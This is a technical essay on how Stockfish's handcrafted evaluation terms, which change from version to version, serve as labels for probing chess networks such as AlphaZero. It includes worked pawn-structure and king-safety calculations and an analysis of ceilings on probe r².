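Stockfish's definition of a backward pawn differs from the book definitions in two ways. If White has pawns on b4, c3 and d4 and Black has one on c4, Stockfish labels the c3 pawn backward, but Kmoch would not, because an enemy pawn stands ahead of it on the file. If White has pawns on c2 and d4 and Black has one on b5, Stockfish counts the c2 pawn as backward because b5 controls c4, even though the pawn can safely move to c3 and defend d4 from there. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180506-0744* (2018) records that the programmer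 protonspring removed this second difference in May 2018, well after the release of Stockfish 8.

Some of Stockfish's penalties have no clear counterpart in chess books. In January 2016, it had a penalty for "unsupported" pawns. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160103-1415* (2016) describes how Savard adjusted this penalty for a pawn that supports two others, such as the g7 pawn when there are pawns on f6, g7 and h6. A player would call the g7 pawn the base of a pawn chain and would worry about it only if the opponent could attack it.

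The pawns term depends only on the positions of the pawns. According to a comment in Stockfish's code, the engine stores the term's results for each pawn formation to avoid recomputing them when the formation recurs. A stored score can't depend on the king or other pieces, which may have moved by then, so the pawn shelter belongs to king safety and passed pawns have their own term.

### A structure scored by hand

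The penalties below are from the 2022 copy of Stockfish's *pawns.cpp*, in units where 208 equals one pawn in Stockfish's displayed score. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8, which has different constants, so the example shows how the features add up but not the exact label they used.

| Feature | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pawn | −1 | −20 |
| Backward pawn | −6 | −19 |
| Usual extra for either, if no enemy pawn is ahead on its file | −15 | −18 |
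| Doubled pawn without another pawn defending it | −11 | −51 |
| Extra for a doubled pawn, if enemy pawns don't yet hold up any of the side's pawns | −17 | −7 |

A pawn earns a bonus if another pawn defends it or stands beside it. If $C$ is a constant for the pawn's rank $R$, the bonus is

$$v = C\,(2 + \phi - o) + 22\,n$$

in the middlegame and $v(R-3)/4$ in the endgame. Here $\phi$ is 1 if a pawn stands beside it, $o$ is 1 if an enemy pawn is ahead on its file, and $n$ is the number of pawns defending it. $C$ is 3 on the second rank, 7 on the third and fourth, and 86 on the seventh.

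Suppose White has pawns on a2, c2, c3, f2, g2 and h2, and Black has pawns on a7, b7, c7, f7, g7 and h7.

| Pawns | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White a2, isolated | −1 | −20 |
| White c2, isolated | −1 | −20 |
| White c3, isolated and doubled | −29 | −78 |
| White f2, g2 and h2, side by side | +18 | −3 |
| Black's six pawns, side by side in threes | +39 | −7 |
| White minus Black | −52 | −114 |

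A player would list White's weaknesses as three isolated pawns, a doubled pair and three pawn islands (separate groups of pawns) to Black's two. The engine also scores White's structure as worse, by 0.25 pawns in the middlegame and 0.55 in the endgame. But in the middlegame, the penalty for isolation totals only 3 units for the three pawns, while Black's larger bonus for pawns standing side by side puts White 21 units behind. The copy that Docs.rs translates, which is closer to Stockfish 8, subtracts 13 units for each isolated pawn in the middlegame, so how much each feature contributes to the score depends heavily on the version.

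If White's g2 pawn moves to g3 and the f2 pawn to f4, they form a chain with the h2 pawn, in which h2 defends g3 and g3 defends f4. White's middlegame bonus for these three pawns rises from 18 to 58.

| White minus Black | Pawns on f2, g2, h2 | Pawns on f4, g3, h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's pawns term, middlegame | −0.25 | −0.06 |
| Stockfish's pawns term, endgame | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| Isolated pawns | 3 | 3 |
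| Files with doubled pawns | 1 | 1 |
| Pawn islands | 1 | 1 |

White has the same weaknesses, but the middlegame label is close to zero again because the bonus for the pawn chain on one side of the board offsets most of the penalty for the weak pawns on the other. A network that detected every isolated and doubled pawn, but not pawn chains, would give the two positions the same score.

The last three rows are labels that McGrath and colleagues programmed. Comparing these labels with Stockfish's pawns term gives only a partial check, because their list omits backward pawns and ordinary connected pawns. They also have a yes-or-no label for an isolated pawn on the queen's file. Players regard that pawn as a weakness in the endgame, but often like the active pieces that come with it in the middlegame. Stockfish's pawns term includes only the weakness, and any compensation appears in other terms,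 such as mobility.

### Passed pawns and the kings

In Stockfish 8, only the front pawn on a file can count as passed. If White has pawns on a4 and a5 and Black has no pawns on the a- and b-files, both white pawns are passed by the standard definition, but the engine counts only the a5 pawn. By 2022 the term also included some pawns that players would call candidate passed pawns. With white pawns on a5 and b5 against a black pawn on a7, the b5 pawn counts as passed because the a5 pawn can support its advance.

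McGrath and colleagues describe the passed pawns term as a bonus that increases as a pawn nears promotion. In the endgame, the score depends just as much on the kings. Apart from small corrections, a passed pawn in Stockfish 8 earns

$$B + q\,\big(k + 5d_{\text{opp}} - 2d_{\text{own}} - d'_{\text{own}}\big)$$

$B$ rises with the pawn's rank, from 7 units on the second to 252 on the seventh. The factor $q$ is 0 on the second and third ranks, then 2, 6, 12 and 20 on the fourth to seventh. If the square in front of the pawn is empty, the bonus $k$ for a free path is 18 if the opponent neither attacks nor occupies any of the squares up to promotion, or 8 if only the next square is safe, plus up to 6 if the pawn's own side defends the path. The distances $d_{\text{opp}}$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ are the number of moves each king needs to reach the square in front of the pawn, and $d'_{\text{own}}$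 is the pawn's own king's distance to the square after that (left out when the pawn is one step from promoting).

Suppose White has a passed pawn on a5 and a king on g2, and no other piece attacks or defends the pawn's path. On the fifth rank, $B$ is 73 and $q$ is 6.

| Black's king | Rank | Free path | Kings | Total | In pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g7 | 73 | 108 | 72 | 253 | 1.02 |
| b7 | 73 | 0 | −78 | −5 | −0.02 |

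Players would agree that the king on b7 makes the pawn much less dangerous. But a network could detect every passed pawn and its rank and still not distinguish these two positions. A low r² for this term could therefore mean that the network doesn't represent how kings and pawns interact, even if the number of passed pawns is easy to predict. In Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison, passed pawns contributed slightly more to NNUE's evaluation than to the handcrafted one, so the term seems to capture something a stronger evaluator also uses.

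### Why probes do badly on pawns

McGrath and colleagues report that labels with low r², such as pawns on the bishop's colour, disproportionately involve pawns. A few labels in the study stay near zero throughout. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty generally causes these low values, as they do for the bishop count.

That explanation works better for some labels than for others. Suppose the network marks each isolated pawn with an activation of size $a$ on the pawn's square, and a given square has a mark in a share $p$ of positions. The probe gives that activation a weight only if doing so reduces the error faster than it adds to the penalty. For rare marks that vary independently from square to square, this requires

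$$p > \frac{\lambda}{2a} \quad\text{for a count,}\qquad p > \frac{4\lambda}{a} \quad\text{for a yes-or-no label on balanced data.}$$

If a side has one isolated pawn on average, spread evenly over 48 squares, the chance $p$ that a given square holds one is about 2%. With marks of size 1 and a penalty of 0.003, the smallest used for numerical labels, the threshold on $p$ for the count is 0.15%. Since $p$ is above this threshold, the probe would use every square and reach an r² above 0.99, so sparsity couldn't explain a low score. More pawns on the board would help, because each mark would appear more often.

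For yes-or-no labels, McGrath and colleagues used larger penalties, 0.01 or 0.1. With these, the threshold is at least 4%, so the probe would use none of the squares and score zero, even though the network marks every isolated pawn. Larger activations lower the threshold, to about 0.3% at 15, the maximum in the study's network.

The study's pairs of labels can test whether sparsity is the problem. If it is, probes should do worse on whether a side has an isolated pawn than on how many it has. If probes fail on both, the network probably doesn't mark isolated pawns this way. Sparsity also can't be a general explanation for labels that depend on squares, because probes did well on whether a side can capture the opposing queen, and queens can stand on any square.

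The count of pawns on the bishop's colour has a different problem, because it applies only when a side has exactly one bishop. If the label is zero otherwise, the probe has to detect that a side has a light-squared bishop or a dark-squared one but not both, which no weighted sum of those two facts can do. It must also count only the pawns on that bishop's colour. Suppose each bishop is present in half of all positions and the numbers of pawns on light and dark squares each average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.2, all independently. Given the exact pawn counts and which bishops are present, the best linear probe would reach an r² of just 0.06.

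Counting pawn islands raises a similar difficulty. The number of islands is the number of files with a pawn minus the number of pairs of adjacent files that both have one. Detecting a pair means multiplying two binary values, one for whether each file has a pawn. AlphaZero could compute these products in its residual blocks, but it can choose a good move without storing the number of islands.

These results may mean that the network never computes some of the counts that people use to describe a pawn structure. It could still evaluate the structure well, for example by detecting that a particular pawn blocks a particular bishop. Poor engine labels can't explain the results, because the counts contain none of Stockfish's weights. The network probably does represent some information about pawns, since an activation in every block responds to opposing central pawns.

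### When the hand-programmed definition is wrong

Even simple labels can contain mistakes. The 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues describes the label for doubled pawns as the number of files that contain "one or more pawns of a given colour", which would count every file with a pawn of that colour. The label's name suggests they meant more than one, and the mistake may be only in the description.

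If the code made the same mistake, r² might not reveal it. In the structure above, White has pawns on five files and Black on six, so the printed definition gives a difference of −1. The intended definition gives +1, because only White has a doubled pair. As long as no file holds three pawns of one colour, the number of files a side occupies equals its number of pawns minus its number of doubled files. So when both sides have the same number of pawns, the wrong label is the right one with its sign reversed, and a probe predicts both equally well.

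The mistake would be easier to notice in the one-sided labels. Under the printed definition, the numeric version would mostly follow how many pawns a side has, which a probe can read from the raw input. The yes-or-no version would be true whenever a side had any pawns. Balancing the data wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because 100,000 games could well contain enough positions where one side has no pawns to balance it.

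The descriptions of isolated pawns don't quite match either. The count requires that no friendly pawns stand on the neighbouring files, but the yes-or-no label leaves out the word "friendly". If that label is taken literally, Black's pawn on b7 would stop White's pawns on a2, c2 and c3 from being isolated, so the label would be false while the count was three. Checking that the label is true exactly when the count is above zero would catch this kind of mistake before anyone fitted a probe.

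## The same term in different versions of Stockfish

Stockfish's programmers kept changing the handcrafted evaluation for years after the release that supplied the AlphaZero labels. "King safety" in Stockfish 8 and "king safety" in Stockfish 15 are different functions with the same name, so a probe could score differently on the two labels even with the same network and positions.

### From Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 16.1

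The table places some of the changes from earlier sections in the release where they first appeared.

| Release | Date | Handcrafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | the source of the AlphaZero labels |
| 9 | early 2018 | the zone around the king no longer grows when the king steps forward, and king danger also counts in the endgame |
| 10 | November 2018 | a new rule for backward pawns |
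| 11 | January 2020 | king safety takes more account of defenders |
| 12 | September 2020 | NNUE becomes the main evaluation |
| 15 | April 2022 | the 2022 constants used in earlier sections |
| 15.1 | December 2022 | the same constants, printed on a new scale |
| 16 | June 2023 | the last release with the handcrafted code |
| 16.1 | February 2024 | the first release without it |

The first Stockfish with NNUE was a separate program, which the encyclopedia article *Evaluation function* dates to 30 May 2020. The programmers merged it into the main engine that August but kept the handcrafted evaluation for lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than precision. In the Stockfish 12 source code archived by Debian, the engine tries the handcrafted evaluation when material and square bonuses favour one side by more than 550 units, a little over 2.6 pawns.

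By December 2022, that limit had risen to 1,760 units, about 8.5 pawns. In a code comment from the December release, the programmers call the handcrafted evaluation "much less accurate but faster" and estimate that choosing between the two evaluations this way gains about 3 Elo. Their estimate in Stockfish 15, released that April, was about 10 Elo. They deleted the handcrafted code in July 2023, shortly after releasing Stockfish 16, so anyone who wants these labels now has to run an old version.

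From version 12 on, the `eval` command still prints a table of the handcrafted terms, but the "final evaluation" below it usually comes from NNUE. That number also shrinks as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so it depends on more than the board. The handcrafted total is on the line marked "classical evaluation".

### One rook in three versions

In the earlier example of doubled rooks, Stockfish 8 and the 2022 versions all count twelve squares for the rook on d1, but they score and print that count differently.

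| Version | Middlegame, units | Endgame, units | Middlegame, printed | Endgame, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43 | 165 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 57 | 165 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 15.1 | 57 | 165 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The endgame bonus is 165 units in all three versions, but each version divides it by a different number before printing it. Stockfish 8 divides by 248, the endgame value of its pawn. Stockfish 15 divides by 208, its own pawn's endgame value, so the same bonus prints as a larger number. Stockfish 15.1 divides by 361, a constant the programmers chose so that a final evaluation of 1.00 means roughly a 50% chance of winning. The handcrafted terms did not change between Stockfish 15 and 15.1, but all their printed values fell by 42%.

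Ferdy's program for annotating games was meant to add a favorable comment about White's mobility when White's mobility score exceeded Black's by half a pawn. Counting only this rook's endgame bonus, the program would add the comment with Stockfish 15 but not with 15.1.

Stockfish 8's mobility numbers also appear in a 2020 offshoot of Stockfish that plays chess variants, for which Romstad, Costalba and colleagues list a separate mobility table for each variant. The table for King of the Hill, where a player can also win by bringing the king to the centre, still has the numbers from Stockfish 8, while ordinary chess has newer ones. The newer evaluation also differs slightly from that of Stockfish 12. A knight on an outpost earns 36 units in the endgame in the offshoot and 34 in Stockfish 12, so a researcher who reports only "Stockfish, 2020" has not fully specified the label.

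### When a change of scale matters

Multiplying every label by the same number doesn't change the r² of an ordinary least-squares probe. It doesn't change the result of Schut and colleagues' test either, because the same positions remain in the top 5%.

In the AlphaZero study, though, the scale matters because of the L1 penalty, as it did for the threats label:

$$k^2\,\mathrm{MSE} + k\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 = k^2\left(\mathrm{MSE} + \frac{\lambda}{k}\lVert w\rVert_1\right)$$

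Here MSE is the mean squared error on the original labels. Multiplying the labels by $k$ has the same effect as dividing the penalty constant $\lambda$ by $k$. From Stockfish 15 to 15.1, $k$ is 208/361, or 0.58, so a $\lambda$ of 0.003 acts like 0.0052. The probe would use fewer activations and could get a lower r² from the same information. Dividing each label by its standard deviation before fitting the probe prevents this.

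Any other change to the label can affect r², even one that keeps the positions in the same order, such as squaring positive danger numbers.

### Mobility with new weights and a new count

For a single piece type, the mobility tables of versions 8 and 15 are nearly rescaled copies of each other. With all mobility counts weighted equally, a linear fit between the two versions' middlegame bonuses has an r² of 0.99 for knights and 0.98 for rooks.

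The relative value of mobility for different pieces changed more. In the middlegame, an extra square for a rook was worth on average 59% as much as one for a knight in version 8, and 73% in version 15. This can change which side the label favours, for example when White has a knight with four squares and a rook with one, while Black has a knight with one square and a rook with eight.

| Middlegame units | Version 8 | Version 12 | Version 15 |
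|---|---|---|---|
| White's knight, 4 squares | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| White's rook, 1 square | −25 | −20 | −24 |
| Black's knight, 1 square | −56 | −53 | −53 |
| Black's rook, 8 squares | 21 | 40 | 41 |
| White minus Black | +16 | −4 | −9 |

Version 8 gives White the higher mobility score, and the later versions give Black the higher score. But such reversals happen only when the two sides' scores are close. If the counts vary independently, with the same standard deviations as in the section on mobility, changing only the weights gives an r² of 0.99 between the one-sided labels of versions 8 and 15. Researchers probably don't need to worry about the exact constants in the mobility table.

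A change in which squares the engine counts matters more. Stockfish 8 gives a queen no credit for squares that an enemy knight, bishop or rook attacks, while versions 12 and later count them. If a queen attacks 14 squares and those enemy pieces attack six of them, version 8 counts eight and awards 43 units in the middlegame, instead of the 72 it would award for all 14.

If the number of guarded squares has a standard deviation of 3 and varies independently of everything else, the r² between the two versions' labels drops from 0.99 to 0.90. Version 8 is arguably closer to what players mean here, since a queen can't safely use a square that a knight guards.

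A probe can score quite differently on two labels even when the r² between them is 0.90. Suppose it scores 0.75 on the first label. If the new part of the second label is unrelated to the old part, and the probe's predictions of the two parts are also unrelated to each other, it will score between 0.68 and 0.78 on the second. Without those assumptions, and ignoring the sparsity penalty, the score could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.96. The extremes require the difference between the labels to closely match what the network does or doesn't represent. That is unlikely for a random change, but more plausible when programmers deliberately correct something that a strong network also handles well.

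### King safety with the same weights and twice the danger

Lists of constants can mislead when the programmers change a definition at the same time. In May 2018, Stéphane Nicolet began counting enemy pawn attacks on the whole zone around the king instead of only the adjacent squares. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180513-0520* (2018) reproduces Nicolet's explanation that this considerably raises the number of attackers and that the weights of the pieces are lower to compensate.

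Suppose Black's king is on g8, a white knight and bishop attack the zone around it, and a white pawn stands on g5. The pawn attacks f6 and h6, which are in the zone but not next to the king. The danger number includes the number of attackers multiplied by the sum of the pieces' weights.

| Version | Knight weight | Bishop weight | Attackers counted | Contribution to the danger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
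| 8 | 78 | 56 | 2 | 268 |
| 10 | 77 | 55 | 4 | 528 |
| 12 | 81 | 52 | 4 | 532 |
| 15 | 76 | 46 | 4 | 488 |

From version 8 to version 10, both weights fall by only one, but the contribution nearly doubles. The weights alone therefore don't show how much king safety changed.

The zone also changed. Version 12 uses a block of nine squares that never extends past the edge of the board, so a king on g8, g7, h8 or h7 has the same zone, from f6 to h8. (The engine then removes squares that two of the king's own pawns defend.) Version 8 counts the white knight on e3 as an attacker of a king on g7, but version 12 doesn't count it as an attacker of a king on any of these four squares.

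By version 12, the danger number also includes the attacker's lead in middlegame mobility. If White's mobility improves by 50 units, even on the far side of the board, Black's danger number rises by 50. The formula therefore links king safety to mobility in version 15, though not in version 8, and a network that represented mobility well would get a somewhat better r² for version 15's king safety.

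Comments in the Stockfish 15 code give estimates of how much each part of the danger number adds to playing strength. The deduction for an attacker without a queen adds the most, about 24 Elo. The number of attacks on squares next to the king adds only about 0.5 Elo, so the programmers could have dropped it with little effect on results.

The label would change a lot more. Each such attack adds 69 to the danger number. If the number is 1,000 and includes four of these attacks, the middlegame penalty is 244 units, compared with 128 without them. An ingredient that barely affects the engine's strength can therefore account for almost half the label in a dangerous position.

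In the later versions, the endgame penalty for king danger is proportional to the danger number instead of its square, which makes it easier for a linear probe to predict. In the earlier example, the best possible r² was 0.51 on the squared penalty, but a probe could reach about 0.73 on the endgame penalty. A researcher who compared the middlegame and endgame labels might conclude that the network represents king safety better in endgames, when the difference came from the formula.

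### A lower threshold for space

The space term switches off when the material on the board falls below a threshold, which is 12,222 units in Stockfish 8 and 12 but 11,551 in Stockfish 15. A comment in the code gives two examples of when this happens, an exchange of queens and an exchange of six minor pieces (knights and bishops). Stockfish 15 keeps the comment, but the second example no longer holds. After six minor pieces leave the board, the remaining pieces are worth about 11,790 units, which is below the old threshold but above the new one.

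In the pawn structure from the section on space, White has pawns on d4 and e4 against Black's on d6 and e6. If each side loses three minor pieces and the count of safe squares stays at 12 for White and 6 for Black, version 15 gives White a middlegame lead of 38 units, or 0.18 pawns, while version 12 gives zero. This changes the label, because version 15 gives different scores to positions that version 12 scored the same.

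### What "winnable" adds to the total

By version 12, the printout also has a row called "winnable", which Stockfish 8 lacks. It adjusts the total for how hard the position is to win, starting from a sum that the code calls complexity:

$$K = 9p + 12n + 9o + 21f + 24i + 51e - 43u - 110$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $p$ | passed pawns, both sides |
| $n$ | all pawns, both sides |
| $o$ | files between the kings minus ranks between them (in version 12) |
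| $f$ | 1 if there are pawns on both halves of the board |
| $i$ | 1 if a king has crossed into the opponent's half |
| $e$ | 1 if only kings and pawns remain |
| $u$ | 1 if $o$ is negative and the pawns are all on one half |

The engine adds $K$ to the endgame total of the side that is ahead, but limits the adjustment so that it cannot change which side is ahead. It then multiplies the result by the scale factor.

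Suppose each side has a rook. White has pawns on f2, g3 and h2 and a king on g2, and Black has pawns on g6 and h7 and a king on g7. There are no passed pawns, and the other terms put White ahead by 250 units, or 1.20 pawns. The five pawns add 60 to $K$, the kings' distance subtracts 45, having all the pawns on one side subtracts 43, and the constant subtracts 110. $K$ is therefore −138, which reduces White's lead to 112 units. Version 12 applies a scale factor of 36/64 to rook endings like this one, so the final lead is 63 units, or 0.30 pawns. In version 15 the factor is 32/64 and the lead is 56 units.

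The "winnable" row in version 12 therefore shows −187, which removes three quarters of White's advantage. Players would largely agree with this reduction, because rook endings with an extra pawn on one side are often drawn. Stockfish 8 makes a simpler correction to its endgame total but doesn't print it, so its printed terms don't always add up to the total. A researcher who replaced version 8's total with version 15's would partly be testing whether the network recognises drawish endings.

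The definition changed again between versions 12 and 15. Suppose White's king has passed Black's and stands two ranks beyond it on the same file. Then $o$ is −2 in version 12 and +2 in version 15. If all the pawns are on one half of the board, the change also removes the deduction of 43, and $K$ rises by 79 units in total, or 0.38 pawns.

### Terms that are zero because the engine stopped early

Versions 12 and 15 both stop the evaluation early when one side is far ahead. They check for this twice, first after adding up material, imbalance and pawns, and again after adding pieces, mobility, king safety and passed pawns. Any term the engine hasn't reached when it stops prints as 0.00. At the second check, only threats and space remain.

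The limits below are averages of the middlegame and endgame scores, for a board with all its pieces except one rook.

| Check | Version 12 | Version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,639 units | 2,055 units |
| Second | 1,539 units | 1,281 units |

An extra rook is worth 1,328 units on this measure in version 15. If the sides are otherwise equal, version 15 stops at the second check and prints zero for threats, even if pieces are under attack, while version 12 continues and computes them. An extra queen stops both versions at the first check. This also happens halfway through an exchange of queens, where mobility and king safety print as zero for both sides although most of the pieces are still on the board.

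Even a small share of these zeros can noticeably lower r² for one-sided labels. Suppose a side's mobility averages 0.8 pawns with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the engine stops early in 3% of positions regardless of mobility. A network that represented mobility perfectly but didn't represent whether the engine had stopped early could reach an r² of only 0.87. Differences between the sides are affected less because they average close to zero.

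In version 15, the second check can also depend on the search. During a game, the engine raises both limits when the search's current best score is far from zero, and it adds a small adjustment based on recent results to the evaluation. The `eval` command sets the best score and the adjustment to zero, so its output depends only on the position. A researcher who recorded the terms during a search could get two different labels for the same position. Unlike the other errors in these labels, this one would not be a fixed function of the position.

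### Why researchers chose version 8

McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8 to relate their results to Sadler and Regan's observations in *Game Changer*. Testing the book's claim that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8 requires Stockfish 8's own imbalance score. A later version might have a better formula, but a difference between AlphaZero and that version would provide little evidence about the claim.

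Sandmann and colleagues also say they wanted their work to be comparable with Sadler and Regan's. They needed proxies that people can interpret, because nobody knows how Leela's network represents safety. Since they mainly compare layers of one network, a function that other researchers can read and rerun is more important than one that judges every position correctly.

The argument is weaker for a general question such as whether AlphaZero represents king safety. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of ground truth "arbitrary", since other engines and other versions of Stockfish would give different scores. Version 8 also has faults that its programmers later corrected, such as the changing size of the king's zone.

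A newer version isn't necessarily a better label, though, and no single release is best for every term. The programmers kept changes that helped the engine win, and some of these made a term match its name less closely, as when mobility became part of king danger. For king safety, a researcher might prefer version 9 or 10 because they use the corrected zone. For queen mobility, version 8's count of safe squares is arguably closer to the intended concept.

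Differences between versions also limit how far one study's results apply to another. Pálsson and Björnsson's finding that king safety contributes little to NNUE's evaluation comes from Stockfish 14.1, which calculates king safety using a different zone and different inputs from the version in the AlphaZero study. The finding is a reason to doubt the older label too, since both versions square a count of attacks, but it doesn't measure that label's error. Pálsson and Björnsson and the three studies that used version 8 each took their labels from a single version, so none of their results show how much a probe's score depends on the version.

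## Telling a bad label from a missing concept

A probe that scores an r² of 0.6 on Stockfish's mobility term leaves 40% of the label's variance unexplained. The network may lack part of what players call mobility, or the label may include things that have little to do with mobility. The 0.6 may also overstate how well the network represents mobility, if the probe relied on something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. Researchers need other measurements to tell these cases apart.

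### The ceiling on r²

As before, write the engine label as $c = h + e$, where $h$ is the intended concept and $e$ is Stockfish's deviation from it. Suppose a network encodes $h$ exactly and carries no information about $e$, and that the two are uncorrelated. The best a linear probe can do is predict $h$ plus the average of $e$. All the remaining variation in $e$ counts as error, so

$$r^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

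If the concept has a standard deviation of 40 centipawns and the label's deviation from it has a standard deviation of 20, their variances are 1,600 and 400. r² then can't rise above 1,600/2,000, or 0.8, even if the network represents the concept perfectly.

If the network represents the concept imperfectly, the two losses multiply. A probe that would score 0.75 against the concept itself scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 against the label. Dividing 0.60 by the ceiling of 0.8 recovers the 0.75, but the ceiling depends on the variance of $e$. Estimating that variance requires a separate measurement of the concept, such as mobility ratings from strong players for a few hundred positions.

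If $h$ and $e$ are correlated, the ceiling becomes

$$r^2_{\max} = \frac{\big(\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Cov}(h,e)\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(h)\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

With the same standard deviations, a correlation of +0.5 raises the ceiling to 0.89 and one of −0.5 lowers it to 0.75. A negative correlation can arise when a score understates the extremes, as Stockfish's king danger penalty does because it is capped.

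### A high r² without the concept

The two standard deviations could also be the other way round, with the concept varying by 20 centipawns and the deviation by 40. If the deviation depends only on the phase, a network that represents the phase but not how freely the pieces can move reaches an r² of 0.8, while one that represents the pieces' freedom perfectly but not the phase reaches only 0.2. A one-sided mobility label might behave like this, because it changes so much as pieces leave the board.

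Most networks will represent some of each. If a probe recovers a share $R_h$ of the concept's variance and a share $R_e$ of the deviation's, and the two parts are unrelated, then

$$r^2 = \frac{R_h\,\mathrm{Var}(h)+R_e\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The table applies this to a label whose variance is 60% concept and 40% deviation.

| Network | Share of the concept recovered | Share of the deviation recovered | r² |
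|---|---|---|---|
| Represents only the concept | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Represents part of both | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Represents mainly phase and material | 33% | 100% | 0.60 |

The same shortcut exists even when the label is perfect, because chess concepts are correlated. If mobility has a correlation of 0.6 with material, a mobility probe on a network that represents only material will reach an r² of 0.36.

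Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured this effect in image networks trained on simulated pictures, where they knew which concepts influenced each network. They probed for concepts that had no influence. When the correlation between such a concept and an influential one rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes assigned the uninfluential concept 8 to 12 times as much importance.

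### Why more positions don't help

A larger dataset makes r² more precise, but in both examples above r² would still be 0.8, because the same function labels the new positions. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an r² of 0.8 measured on the 30,000 test positions that McGrath and colleagues used has a standard error of about 0.002. With a million test positions, the standard error would be about 0.0004.

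Averaging repeated labels would reduce the error in human ratings, but not in Stockfish's labels. If four players rate every position independently, and each player's random errors have a quarter of the concept's variance, averaging their ratings raises the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.94.

Choosing different positions changes r², but not always for the better. Using only positions with equal material removes much of the material shortcut, but it can also make the concept vary less. If the standard deviation of the concept falls from 40 to 20 centipawns while that of the deviation stays at 20, the ceiling drops from 0.8 to 0.5. An r² from master games is therefore not directly comparable with one from puzzles or online blitz.

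### Labels from several versions

If two versions of Stockfish had deviations of equal size that were unrelated to each other and to the concept, the correlation between their labels would equal the ceiling. In the earlier estimate for mobility, the labels of versions 8 and 15 had an r² of 0.90 with each other, or a correlation of 0.95, which would put the ceiling at 0.95. The real ceiling is probably lower, because the versions share much of their code and so make many of the same errors, which comparing them can't reveal. For example, both give a knight credit for squares where the enemy queen could safely capture it.

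Comparing the labels from Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 10 is more useful for checking a particular result. If r² for king safety fell in late blocks with version 8's label but not with version 10's, the fall would depend on the label. If r² fell with both, the cause could still be an error the versions share. A label from an unrelated program, or a plain count of legal moves, would be a stricter check.

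### Removing phase and material

A researcher can first predict the label from the phase and the piece counts alone, without any activations. If this gives $r_0^2$ and a probe that also uses the activations gives $r^2$, the activations explain this share of what was left:

$$\frac{r^2-r_0^2}{1-r_0^2}$$

A probe with an r² of 0.8 looks less impressive if phase and material alone give 0.6, since the activations then explain only half of the remaining variance. McGrath and colleagues' raw-input baseline partly controls for this, but its sparsity penalty probably kept it from capturing material differences well. Giving a small model the dozen or so piece counts directly would avoid that problem.

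Because of the way Stockfish blends middlegame and endgame values, subtracting a linear fit to phase leaves some of the phase's effect behind. Grouping the positions by phase and probing each group separately works better. If phases are evenly spread, eight equal groups reduce the variance in phase within each group to 1/64 of the original. A shortcut based on phase that explained half of a label's variance over all positions would then explain less than 2% within a group.

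Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, describes probing Stockfish's NNUE one game phase at a time. The network groups positions by total number of pieces, including pawns, but Stockfish's phase formula ignores pawns. In principle, a position with 20 pieces can have any phase from 0 (all sixteen pawns, the kings and two rooks) to 128 (four pawns and every other piece). Grouping positions by the formula's value would control for phase more tightly.

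Either correction can remove too much. A king is safer once the opponent's queen is gone, so some of the variance that king safety shares with material belongs to the intended concept. Any signal that remains after the correction is evidence that the network represents more than piece counts, but it may understate how well the network represents king safety.

Rane and colleagues' own method reverses the usual direction by dividing the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts on a list, plus a share that none of them explains. Where two concepts overlap, the stronger one gets the shared part. In the simulation, the importance assigned to concepts without influence grew by a factor of at most 1.2 as the correlation increased. For a chess network, the list could include phase, piece counts and Stockfish's terms. A term that shared most of its variance with material would then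 get little credit. The method still takes every label as given, so it can expose a deviation only if the deviation is also on the list, as phase would be.

### Ingredients and worst errors

Many of Stockfish's terms combine simpler facts, which researchers can probe separately. If probes do well on the number of attackers, the undefended squares and the pawn shelter, but badly on king safety as a whole, the network represents the simpler facts, and the problem lies in how Stockfish combines them. If probes do badly on only one of these facts, the network may well lack it.

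A linear probe may do badly on a term even with perfect access to its ingredients, as with the squared danger number. Researchers can measure this limit for any term by training a linear model to predict it from its exact ingredients. But the ingredients are also Stockfish's choices, so probes for all of them could do badly on a network that evaluates king safety by other signs.

The positions where a probe errs most can suggest what is wrong with a label. For example, the worst errors on the total score involved queens that could be captured. McGrath and colleagues suggest that if a probe predicts a concept well in half of all positions and badly in the rest, researchers could use what each half has in common to refine the concept. More systematically, researchers could try to predict the errors from simple facts, such as whether a capture is pending, and test those predictions on new positions.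 If probes on the network from AlphaZero's second training run made the same large errors, the errors would not be an accident of the first run, though both networks might still lack the same concept.

Refining the label to fit the network can become circular. Pálsson suggests that programmers could adjust Stockfish's handcrafted king safety to imitate NNUE more closely. That may improve an evaluation function, but a probe's success on the adjusted label would no longer be independent evidence that NNUE represents king safety. Researchers would need to justify each change on chess grounds or test the new label on a different network.

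### Upper and lower bounds

Another remedy is to train a separate model to predict the label directly from the board. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), describe this as an upper bound for a probe's score. They warn that such a model may need about as much data as the network under study. AlphaZero, for example, trained on about four billion positions, counting repeats. Stockfish can at least label new positions automatically.

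In theory the upper bound on a probe's score for an engine label is 1, because the label is an exact function of the position. If a separate model trained to predict the label reaches 0.95, a probe's 0.6 can't be due to a label that is too hard to learn. But the bound doesn't show whether the label measures the concept it is named after, since the separate model also learns Stockfish's peculiarities. A model given only the pawn positions would take less compute to train and would perhaps be more informative, because it would show how much of a king safety score a probe could obtain from pawns alone.

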